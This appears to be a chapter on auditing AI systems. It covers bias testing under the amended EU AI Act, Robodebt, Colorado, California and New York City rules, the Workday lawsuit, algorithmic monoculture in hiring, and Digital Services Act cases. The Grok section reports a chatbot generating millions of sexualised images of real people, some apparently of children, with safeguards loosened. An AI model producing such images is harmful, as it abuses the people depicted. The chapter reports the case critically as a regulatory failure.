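Collecting less personal data can conflict with checking for discrimination. The employer cannot compare how the tool treats groups A and B unless it knows who belongs to each. If the groups differ in ethnicity, it needs what EU law calls special category data, which organisations generally may not use without a specific exception. This category also includes health and religion, but not sex or age. An employer that holds no such data protects applicants from its misuse, but may never notice that it is overlooking qualified people from group B.

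The amended EU AI Act creates a narrow exception. Under Article 4a, which the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added in July, developers of high-risk systems may use special category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and strong security measures include replacing names with codes.
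- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why nothing else would do.

The article replaces a provision that covered only developers of high-risk systems. Deployers, and developers of other AI, can now use the exception too, if the bias could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. This should help the employer, which may be the only party that can see how its recruiters use the scores. However, the extension does not require anyone to test for bias, so an employer that does not want to know about it can still choose not to test.

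How much data is "strictly necessary" depends on the size of the gap the employer wants to detect. The tool shortlists 25% of group A and 12.5% of group B. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large at the usual 5% significance level, the employer needs about 150 people from each group. A random sample of 375 applicants would provide them, if everyone answered. To detect a gap between 25% and 22%, the employer would need about 3,100 people from each group, so it would have to collect the ethnicity of roughly 7,800 of its 10,000 applicants.

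The deletion rule also makes it harder to detect bias that appears after a correction. Amsterdam corrected the bias in Smart Check, but bias in the opposite direction appeared during the pilot. An employer that deleted its data after the first correction would have to collect new data to discover such a reversal. It could survey a new sample of applicants each year and keep their answers from recruiters. However, applicants who expect discrimination may be the least willing to answer, and if many decline, the survey could miss the gap the employer is looking for.

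## Legal compliance

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran Robodebt, an automated scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job, claimed benefits for the other half and correctly reported no income. The software would spread her A$20,800 over the whole year, count A$800 as income for each fortnight on benefits, and calculate a debt. She would then have to disprove it, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

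By law, benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight, so average earnings could not prove a debt. The scheme claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million. In 2023, a Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives while facing debts. Under a 2020 settlement, the government refunded the money, cancelled the outstanding debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

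No law allowed the Australian government to raise debts the way it did under Robodebt, and government lawyers had warned of this in 2014, before the scheme began. The software had not been hacked and used no machine learning. It correctly divided annual income by 26 to get a fortnightly average. A review therefore has to identify legal problems and also make someone with the power to stop the project answerable for its findings.

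### Turning the law into questions

For each law that might matter, a reviewer can ask whether it applies to this use, what it requires, what evidence would show that the organisation complies, and who is answerable if it doesn't. The table applies these questions to the benefits office's claim-ranking model, assuming the office is in the EU.

| Law | What it requires | Evidence | Who is answerable |
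|---|---|---|---|
| Social security law | A legal power to stop payments during a check | The exact provision, and a lawyer's written opinion on this payment rule | The office |
| Data protection law | A data protection impact assessment | The finished assessment, and proof that the safeguards work | The office |
| Equality law | No unjustified disadvantage for a protected group | Error rates for each group | The office, and possibly the developer |
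| Administrative law | Reasons for a decision, and a way to appeal | A sample of letters, and the time appeals take | The office |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Risk management | Test results and the limits set beforehand | The developer |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | A fundamental rights impact assessment | The assessment, and the notice to the regulator | The office |

The reviewer has to ask about the exact rule the office will apply, because a law that lets the office investigate claims does not necessarily let it withhold money while it investigates. If the office's lawyers are asked only about "checking claims with AI", they might approve it without learning that payments stop.

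A policy document that promises human review shows only what the office intends. The outcomes of past reviews are better evidence. Only 20% of the claims the model flags contain errors, so if investigators confirmed 90% of the flags, they would probably be approving the model's mistakes.

### Risk management under the EU AI Act

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets extra requirements for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as hiring, credit or welfare, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Article 9 requires the developer, which the act calls the "provider", to manage the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life.

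The developer first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended. It then estimates those risks, including under foreseeable misuse, and adds any discovered after launch. It must remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot remove, and give deployers the information and training they need. The residual risk must be acceptable, although the act doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

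Testing has to use measures and thresholds that the developer defined in advance and that suit the intended purpose. For the hiring tool, the software company might require a true positive rate of at least 60% in each group. The tool would fail because it finds 67% of the qualified people in group A but only 33% of those in group B. If the company set only an overall threshold of 50%, the same tool would pass, since it finds 1,600 of the 3,000 qualified applicants (53%). A reviewer should therefore ask why the developer chose its thresholds and whether the system met them.

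Article 9 covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The developer does not control the rule that stops a claimant's payments. Article 15 sets separate requirements for security. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, confirms that a system meeting certain conditions of the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The developer would still have to deal with the system's other risks.

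### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. These deployers are public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The benefits office would have to do this assessment. A private employer using the hiring tool generally would not, even though hiring is a high-risk use, so its data protection impact assessment may be the only impact assessment it has to do.

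The assessment has six parts, which the benefits office could complete as follows:

1. **The process.** The model ranks 20,000 claims a year, investigators check 2,000, and payments stop during the check.
2. **Time and frequency.** The office runs the model every week for two years, and then decides whether to renew the contract.
3. **The people affected.** They include claimants, their children and other dependants. The office lists groups at particular risk, such as people with irregular wages.
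4. **The specific risks.** Some 1,600 honest claimants a year lose six weeks of income, and the figures for each group show who they are. The office has to take into account what the developer has told it about the system's limits.
5. **Human oversight.** The office names the investigators who can overrule the score, and states how much time they have for each file.
6. **What happens if things go wrong.** The office sets out who can suspend the model, how claimants complain, and how quickly it restores a wrongly stopped payment.

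The office then notifies the regulator of the results. It must update the assessment if any of these facts change, and public bodies must also put a summary in an EU database. The amended act lets deployers refer to their data protection impact assessment or copy parts of it. It also requires the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire, including an automated tool, to simplify the work.

A questionnaire should make assessments cheaper and easier to compare, but it may encourage deployers to give standard answers. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, sets out a fuller method for EU-funded researchers. It starts with planning, scoping and identifying risks, then moves on to analysing and managing them. The note, which is unofficial advice, also has a separate section on the participation of other people. Mantelero points out that a single fault can affect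 several rights. For example, a medical AI system that under-represents some groups may harm their rights to health and equal treatment.

A more basic weakness is that Article 27 specifies what deployers must document but sets no level of harm at which they must abandon the plan. The office could accurately describe the loss to 1,600 honest people, notify the regulator and go ahead, unless another law prohibited it.

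### The delay to December 2027

These duties were due to apply to listed uses, such as hiring and welfare, from 2 August 2026. The July amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The official reason is that technical standards and guidance were late, and some countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies. The EU concluded that keeping the original date would raise costs too much. The standard on bias was still a draft in October 2026, which is some evidence for this. A developer that had to comply in August might have paid for one set of tests and then found that the final standard required another.

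Critics disagree about what is wrong with the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the amendments "more cosmetic than real". On this view, companies will face the same burden later. Digital rights groups object that people have to wait longer for protection. The hiring tool misses 1,400 qualified applicants a year, or nearly 1,900 over the 16 months of the delay. The act would not have prevented all of these mistakes, and equality and data protection law still apply in the meantime, but the delay saves developers money and leaves applicants with less protection.

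A developer that sells the first unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. This spares companies from recertifying products already in use, but it also gives the software company a reason to launch in November 2027 rather than January 2028. Unchanged systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, while those for private employers have no final deadline.

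### Colorado's notices and appeals

Colorado has dropped its plan to require impact assessments for AI systems. Its 2024 AI act, which never took effect, would have required deployers to use reasonable care, run a risk management programme and assess the impact of their systems. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* reports that the new act contains none of these three duties.

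The new act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), gives rights to individuals instead. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about jobs, education, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare and essential public services. A Colorado employer that used the hiring tool would have to tell applicants about it beforehand, though a prominent public notice would be enough. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, the employer would have to describe in plain language the decision and the tool's part in it.

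The applicant could then ask which tool and what kinds of data the employer had used, correct any wrong facts, and request a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to change the decision. They must look at the original evidence and not default to the tool's output. Applicants have no right to correct a score or prediction, so someone could fix a wrong employment date but not a low rating.

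Unlike an unpublished impact assessment, these rights give a rejected person something to act on, but people have to use them. Suppose 5% of the 8,000 applicants who miss the shortlist request a review, and each review takes half an hour. The employer would spend 200 hours on 400 reviews. If qualified people were as likely to ask as everyone else, 70 of the 1,400 qualified people the tool missed would be reconsidered. None of the reviews would show that group B's selection rate is half of group A's. An assessment before launch could reveal this and help every later applicant, if the employer did it honestly and acted on it.

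Goodwin expects some of the abandoned measures to return because developers and deployers can still be liable under the state's discrimination laws, and following the new act is no defence. A company that faces such a claim will want test results to show that it took care. This incentive may be strong for a large company with lawyers, but it is probably weaker for a small employer that has never been sued. Only the attorney general can enforce the new act itself, and until 2030 companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first.

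The reviewer also needs to check the exceptions. The act excludes some technology used for fraud prevention, and a benefits office might argue that its ranking model is exempt on those grounds. They would have to establish whether the model looks for fraud or mostly finds honest mistakes.

### Colorado's draft rules and the xAI lawsuit

The act covers a tool only if its output "materially influences" a decision, and the attorney general must write rules by 1 January 2027 to implement parts of the act. Under a draft of those rules from 6 October, an output about a person would be presumed to materially influence a decision about them if the decision-maker saw the output and the decision agreed with it. The company could rebut this presumption, for instance by showing that its staff had independently reviewed substantial information.

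In Crenshaw's (2026) *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the US Chamber of Commerce objects that the rule treats correlation as causation. A good recruiter and a good tool will often agree, so the rule would penalise accuracy. The objection is sound but incomplete, because a recruiter who has already seen the score may not know how much it affected their judgment. An employer could check this by measuring how much its recruiters over-rely on the score.

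The Chamber also opposes rules that would make deployers name each source of personal data and give people their final score on request. It argues that companies cannot trace every supplier's sources, and that people could use the scores to work out how a model operates. It wants at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general has offered only to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations". EPIC, a privacy group, joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in asking for stronger rules.

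Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 act in court in April 2026, arguing among other things that it was too vague and burdened trade between states, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

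A judge then shielded companies from penalties under the 2024 act at the joint request of xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*). The case was still running in October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The new act has no general duty to prevent disparate impact, so the department's main objection seems much weaker against it.

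### California's risk assessments

California grants individual rights and also requires risk assessments. Its privacy agency finished the regulations in September 2025. A business must assess the risks before it uses automated technology for a significant decision, such as whom to hire. It must record the purpose, the personal data, the benefits, the possible harms and the safeguards, then decide whether to go ahead. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit uses whose privacy risks outweigh their benefits. The business must review each assessment at least every three years, and update it sooner after a major change. It has until the end of 2027 to assess uses that began before 2026. From April 2028, businesses must report their assessments to the agency, and an executive must vouch for the report.

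The rules on automated decisions themselves take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that they cover far fewer tools than Colorado's. They apply to a tool only if the business uses its output without human involvement. Reviewers count as involved only if they understand the output, consider other relevant information and can change the decision. The hiring tool is covered if recruiters never open the 8,000 applications that miss the shortlist, but probably not if a trained recruiter reads each one properly.

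The table compares the rules for an employer that uses the hiring tool.

| | EU AI Act | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment before use | By the developer; private employers are generally exempt from the rights assessment | Not required by the new act | By the employer |
| Rights of a rejected applicant | An explanation of the tool's role | An explanation, correction of facts and a human review | Information about the decision, and an opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions |
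| Small employers | Covered | Covered | Exempt below about $28 million in revenue, unless they handle or sell a lot of personal data |
| Start | 2 December 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; assessments of older uses by the end of 2027 |

One of California's exceptions could encourage testing. An employer need not offer the opt-out or appeal if it uses the tool only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The employer would need evidence that the tool works and that it does not unlawfully discriminate, and Group B's selection rate would be an obvious problem for showing the latter.

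### New York City's compulsory audits

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, under which employers that use hiring tools must have an independent auditor check them for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and notify applicants. The summary compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. Fines reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

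For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found only 18 audit reports (4.6% of employers) and 13 notices to applicants (3.3%). The study could not show how many of the other employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, and the law covers a tool only if it replaces or largely determines a human decision, which employers judge for themselves.

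The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The city department in charge had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied heavily on complaints but received only two in about two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline about hiring tools, three out of four calls did not reach the right department. Applicants also may not know that a tool scored them, so the low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance.

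Even full compliance would not have made the tools fair, because Local Law 144 requires an audit but sets no minimum result. The employer in the hiring example could publish a selection ratio of 0.50, notify its applicants and keep using the tool. An audit can also pool data from several employers, which could hide a problem at one of them. Published audit figures do help rejected applicants bring a discrimination claim, and may embarrass an employer into changing its tool.

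The evidence from New York is mainly about weak enforcement. It suggests that a law of this kind needs a regulator that looks for violations itself and a definition that employers can't easily interpret to avoid the law. Neither the study nor the comptroller measured whether audited tools treated applicants better, so the evidence doesn't show that audits are useless.

### Developer and deployer in court

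When a hiring tool discriminates, the employer and the software company can each blame the other. *Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether the software company can avoid liability by arguing that the employer made the decision. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose personnel software is used by thousands of organisations, after many employers on its platform had rejected him. In 2024, the judge allowed the claim that Workday acted as the employers' agent to go ahead, which could make the company liable even though it was not the one hiring.

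In May 2025, the judge let older applicants join the age discrimination claim against Workday as a group. The proposed group covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since September 2020 and were denied "employment recommendations" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard at that stage as a low bar. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that the judge has also allowed claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there.

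More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group and refuse wider classes that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions, that each customer chooses and configures its own features, and that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and the court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated.

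Workday also points out that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference. People join such a lawsuit because employers rejected them, so nearly everyone in it will report a rejection either way. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants succeeded, with the features on and off. But the data Workday handed over contains no ages, and the applicants' expert did not analyse age or give an opinion on causes. An organisation that buys such a tool should agree in the contract who will keep the records needed for this comparison.

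### How the law divides responsibility

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, argues that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, which often have less power and fewer resources. The committee wants responsibility to fall on whoever can best prevent the harm. It calls for an AI bill and a new regulator because existing regulators each cover only some harms and no single body coordinates them.

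Who can best prevent a harm depends on its cause. Only the software company can change how the model learned to score career gaps, and only the employer can have recruiters read the applications below the cut-off. Colorado's act tries to reflect this by dividing fault according to each side's part in the discrimination. Suppose a court awards rejected applicants $1 million and finds the software company 70% at fault. The company owes $700,000 and the employer $300,000. A contract clause that makes the employer pay the company's share is generally void. If the company goes bankrupt, the applicants may lose the $700,000, because the act doesn't itself make each side liable for the whole sum.

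A Colorado developer is not liable for uses that it neither intended nor advertised. If the software company marketed its tool for office jobs and the employer used it to hire lorry drivers, the employer would probably be responsible. The rule is fair to a company that could not have foreseen the use, but it also gives developers a reason to describe their products narrowly in contracts. A reviewer should compare the contract's description with the sales material and how customers use the product.

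Under the EU act, a deployer can take on the developer's duties, including risk management. This would happen if the benefits office turned a general-purpose system into a tool for ranking claims. The original developer would then have to provide documents, disclose known weaknesses and give access for testing, unless it had clearly said that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence to that effect in the terms of use could leave the office responsible for a model that it can't properly examine.

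### Lawful harm and unlawful benefit

A system can meet every legal requirement and still do serious harm. Suppose parliament expressly allows the benefits office to stop payments during a check. The office completes its assessments, the error rates are similar across protected groups, and every claimant can appeal. About 1,600 honest people a year would still go six weeks without income. The law sets a minimum that legislators could agree on, often before anyone had measured the effects of a particular system. A reviewer should report this harm even if it is legal, because the office can change its payment rule.

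A useful system can also be unlawful. Suppose the office matched hospital records with its own files and found 3,000 sick people who had never claimed extra money they were entitled to. If no law allowed the office to use the hospital records, the project would be illegal, and patients who feared that officials could read their files might tell their doctors less. The office could instead ask patients for consent, have hospitals hand out claim forms, or ask parliament for a new power, though each of these would take longer and might reach fewer people. If the office used the records anyway because it was sure the project did good, it would be making a decision that the law had left to patients and parliament. The officials behind Robodebt could also say they had a legitimate aim, since some people had been overpaid.

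## Effects on society

Even a careful assessor will miss some harms by checking a system's decisions one at a time. If one employer wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant loses one chance at a job, but if most employers in the region use the same tool, the same mistake could keep that person out of work. Such harms can arise because a system runs at a very large scale, because many organisations share it, or because people change their behaviour in response to it.

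### Ten employers with one tool

Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If the employers decide independently, the probability that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If they all use the same tool with the same settings, an applicant rejected by one is rejected by all, so the probability is 1 in 2. Out of 10,000 applicants, about 10 would be rejected by all ten employers in the first case and 5,000 in the second.

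The average applicant passes screening at five employers in both cases. Each employer also sees the same rejection rate, and possibly the same accuracy and the same gap between groups, so none of them could discover the problem from its own records. If the ten employers were spread evenly over five independent tools, only 1 applicant in 32 would be rejected by all ten.

Researchers call this reliance on the same or similar algorithms "algorithmic monoculture", a term borrowed from farming, where a single disease can wipe out a region that plants only one crop. The usual worry is a sudden change, such as a new kind of job that the shared tool scores badly. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without one. In their model, each firm ranks candidates by its own judgment or with a common algorithm. Even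 if the algorithm is more accurate than any one firm's judgment, firms that all use it can end up with worse employees overall, because a firm that hires second gets the next candidate on the same list instead of one chosen from an independent ranking. The algorithm may still be each firm's best choice, so competition doesn't necessarily correct the problem.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Picking on the Same Person* that outcomes become more alike whenever systems share components, such as training data or an underlying model. Two employers using different hiring products might therefore reject many of the same people if both products are built on the same language model.

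### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real hiring. It uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by one company, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to pick out people who played like the employer's current staff. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applicants, and employers were unlikely to consider those people further. The company kept game results for 330 days and reused them for new applications, so one bad session could hurt an applicant's chances at several employers.

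Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. If applicants had faced an independent 41.8% chance of rejection for each position, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough because some positions were harder to get than others, but the researchers also calculated a baseline from the actual rejection rates, and the observed figure was higher for every number of applications.

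In an earlier experiment, economists sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. Bommasani and colleagues found that repeated rejections there were about as common as they would be if the decisions were independent. They take this as a sign that the excess of repeated rejections at pymetrics may come from centralised screening.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because real applicants differ in ability, whereas the economists designed their fictional ones to be about equally appealing. If ten employers with separate tools each reject 30% of strong applicants and 70% of weak ones, and half of all applicants are weak, each employer rejects half overall. The share rejected by all ten is 0.5 × 0.7¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 1.4%, which is 14 times the figure for identical applicants (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%), even though the employers share no tools. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that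 they had no measure of applicants' quality, so they could show that the same people were turned down repeatedly, but not how many of them would have done the jobs well.

The researchers also had pymetrics score a random sample of past applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant got recommendations from at least 52 of them. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied only for jobs related to those they had actually sought, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection from every job below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

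Pooling the data also hid adverse impact on Black applicants in some positions. Across all positions, they were selected at 90% of the rate for white applicants, which passes the four-fifths rule, but 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on them when examined separately.

### Whether shared tools leave more people without work

Someone rejected at the screening stage may still be hired elsewhere. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) responds to the fear of exclusion by looking at who ends up with a job. If ten employers have one vacancy each and rank the same 20 people in the same order, the first employer hires the top person, the second hires the next, and so on. Ten people are left without jobs, the same number as if each employer had its own ranking. In this case, a shared tool changes which people are left out, and perhaps how fairly they are chosen.

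The argument works best when employers keep going down the list until they fill their vacancies, and less well if they would rather leave a post empty than hire someone below the cut-off. It also offers little reassurance to a person whom the shared tool misjudges. The same paper recounts the case of Kyle Behm, who was rejected repeatedly and eventually learned that all the firms had used the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. He would probably have had a better chance with ten different tools, since one of them might have ignored the condition.

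Language models may produce a milder version of the effect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated firms that each interview the top 25% of applicants. With ten firms and random preferences, about 6% of applicants (0.75¹⁰) would get no interview. Exclusion was somewhat higher when firms all used one company's models, or all used the latest ones, than when they chose models at random. The simulation did not account for how well applicants suited the jobs. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) adds that correlated biases in language models can make exclusion rates unequal.

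### When people adapt

Applicants also change their behavior in response to such tools. If they learn that they now need 25 applications to be as likely to succeed as they were with 10, many will send 25. The employer in the hiring example could then receive 25,000 applications instead of 10,000. Its shortlist still has room for only 2,000, so each application's chance of being shortlisted would fall from 20% to 8%, and recruiters would have less time to read those the tool rejects. Applicants may also copy phrases that seem to score well, until the score depends more on who has read the advice than on who can do the job. Testing the tool on last year's CVs would not reveal these effects, because last year's applicants had not yet reacted to it.

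### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to look for harms on this scale. Under Article 34, they must assess four categories of "systemic risks" that come from the design, operation or use of their services.

| Category | A possible example involving AI |
|---|---|
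| Illegal content | Adverts that use a faked video of a celebrity to sell a fraudulent investment |
| Fundamental rights | A ranking system that shows job adverts mostly to men |
| Civic debate, elections and public security | Thousands of automated accounts that post about one candidate |
| Gender-based violence, public health, children, and physical and mental well-being | A feed that shows a teenager one video about extreme dieting after another |

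Platforms must assess these risks at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, such as changing their design or how they rank posts. Independent auditors check compliance every year, at the platforms' expense. Platforms must publish their assessment, their measures and the audit report within three months of receiving the report, but may remove confidential information.

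The table's example of a teenager's feed resembles a real case. In November 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest platforms, preliminarily found TikTok in breach because of a "rabbit hole effect" in its recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Each video in such a sequence might pass a content check, since the harm comes from repetition.

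Annual risk reporting can also become a routine that does little to reduce the risk. On 3 December, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) said that Meta had not properly assessed the likelihood or severity of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram, some of which used AI-generated content to impersonate public figures. It said that millions of these adverts had appeared billions of times in the EU, and that the risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual reports. Meta can reply before the Commission makes a final decision, and could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover if that decision goes against it.

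### Grok's image editing

In December 2025, the chatbot Grok began to offer image generation and editing to all users of the social network X, according to a lawsuit described in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Elon Musk controls both X and Grok's developer, then called xAI and now SpaceX Super Intelligence. Users could ask Grok in a few words to undress a real person in a photograph. Many did so, mostly with pictures of women, and the resulting images, some of which appeared to show children, spread on X.

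Even one such image is a serious harm, and a single test prompt could have revealed that Grok would make it, but not how many people would ask for one. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated the scale from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X over 11 days from 29 December. It classified about 65% as sexualised, which suggests a total of about 3 million, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. *The New York Times* estimated more conservatively that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images posted over nine days in the same period were sexualised images of women.

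*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) presents the CCDH figure as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which is more than the method can support. An estimate of 23,000 corresponds to about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH also counted people in swimwear or underwear, which not every country's law on abuse images would cover. It did not examine the prompts, so its total of 3 million includes an unknown number of pictures whose subjects had consented or which were already sexualised. The episode was still large despite these uncertainties.

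These estimates also suggest that X could have discovered the problem by reviewing a small sample of images. If a limited trial had produced sexualised images at only a tenth of the rate that CCDH measured, a reviewer who looked at 100 random results would have seen six or seven. Trial users might have behaved better than a crowd copying a trend, but X could have extended the feature to more users in stages and reviewed another 100 results each time.

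#### The missing assessment

On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened a case to examine whether X had assessed the risks of adding Grok's features and whether it had sent the Commission a special report before launching them. The Commission said the risks "seem to have materialised" (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). According to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*, the failures under investigation would, if proven, breach Articles 34, 35 and 42 of the Digital Services Act.

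Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system, and that the Commission should stop platforms from choosing which features to leave out. The Commission has not yet ruled on this. Vergnolle also cites internal documents which suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

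The British regulator Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists duties that X may have failed to meet, including the duty to carry out "suitable and sufficient" risk assessments for illegal content and for children.

#### Where the cases stand

| Case | Start | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission against X | 26 January | Open, with no decision |
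| Ofcom against X | 12 January | Ofcom is deciding whether X broke the law |
| Virginia and Oregon against X, SpaceX and related companies | 23 November | Newly filed |
| Private lawsuits over images made from childhood photographs | Reported in November | Allegations, with no ruling reported |
| Grok's developer against users | July | At least three lawsuits filed |

Ofcom moved to the decision stage on 14 October. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom had found that some users could reach pornography without an age check. X fixed this, and Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and complaint handling. If Ofcom concludes that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before the final one. The News International also reports that Reuters had separately found that Grok still produced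 sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

The two US states are suing under consumer protection law. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards, and that Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and not to treat words such as "teenage" as necessarily meaning under age. After the outcry in January, including temporary bans in Malaysia and Indonesia, Grok restricted image generation and editing to paying users. Virginia says this merely made the abuse profitable. *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the private lawsuits, whose plaintiffs say that Grok created naked images from pictures taken when they were children.

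The developer calls such material abhorrent, says it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics, and holds that the people who make the images should be prosecuted. In July it sued a South Carolina man, which *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as the first case of its kind. A user's guilt does not clear the developer, which chose which requests Grok would accept. The fixes were also incomplete. In June, *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (Clubic, 2026) reported that *Wired* had found dozens of such images still on Grok's own website. It also reported that SpaceX had put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

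#### The EU ban

The July amendments to the EU's AI Act ban AI systems made to produce sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The final vote in Parliament was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It also covers systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such output, and it applies to deployers, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The rule on missing safeguards matters most for a general-purpose product such as Grok, because its developer can truthfully say that it has other uses. National authorities enforce the ban, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, according to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026).

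A day after the EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps took effect, people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification websites, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but small, anonymous sites may be hard to fine. Benton (2026), in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*, reports that the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms. Pressing the platforms may achieve more, because the apps' makers need somewhere to find customers. Vergnolle doubts that new rules were the answer when the EU had not finished enforcing the ones it had.

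### Jobs, generated content and energy

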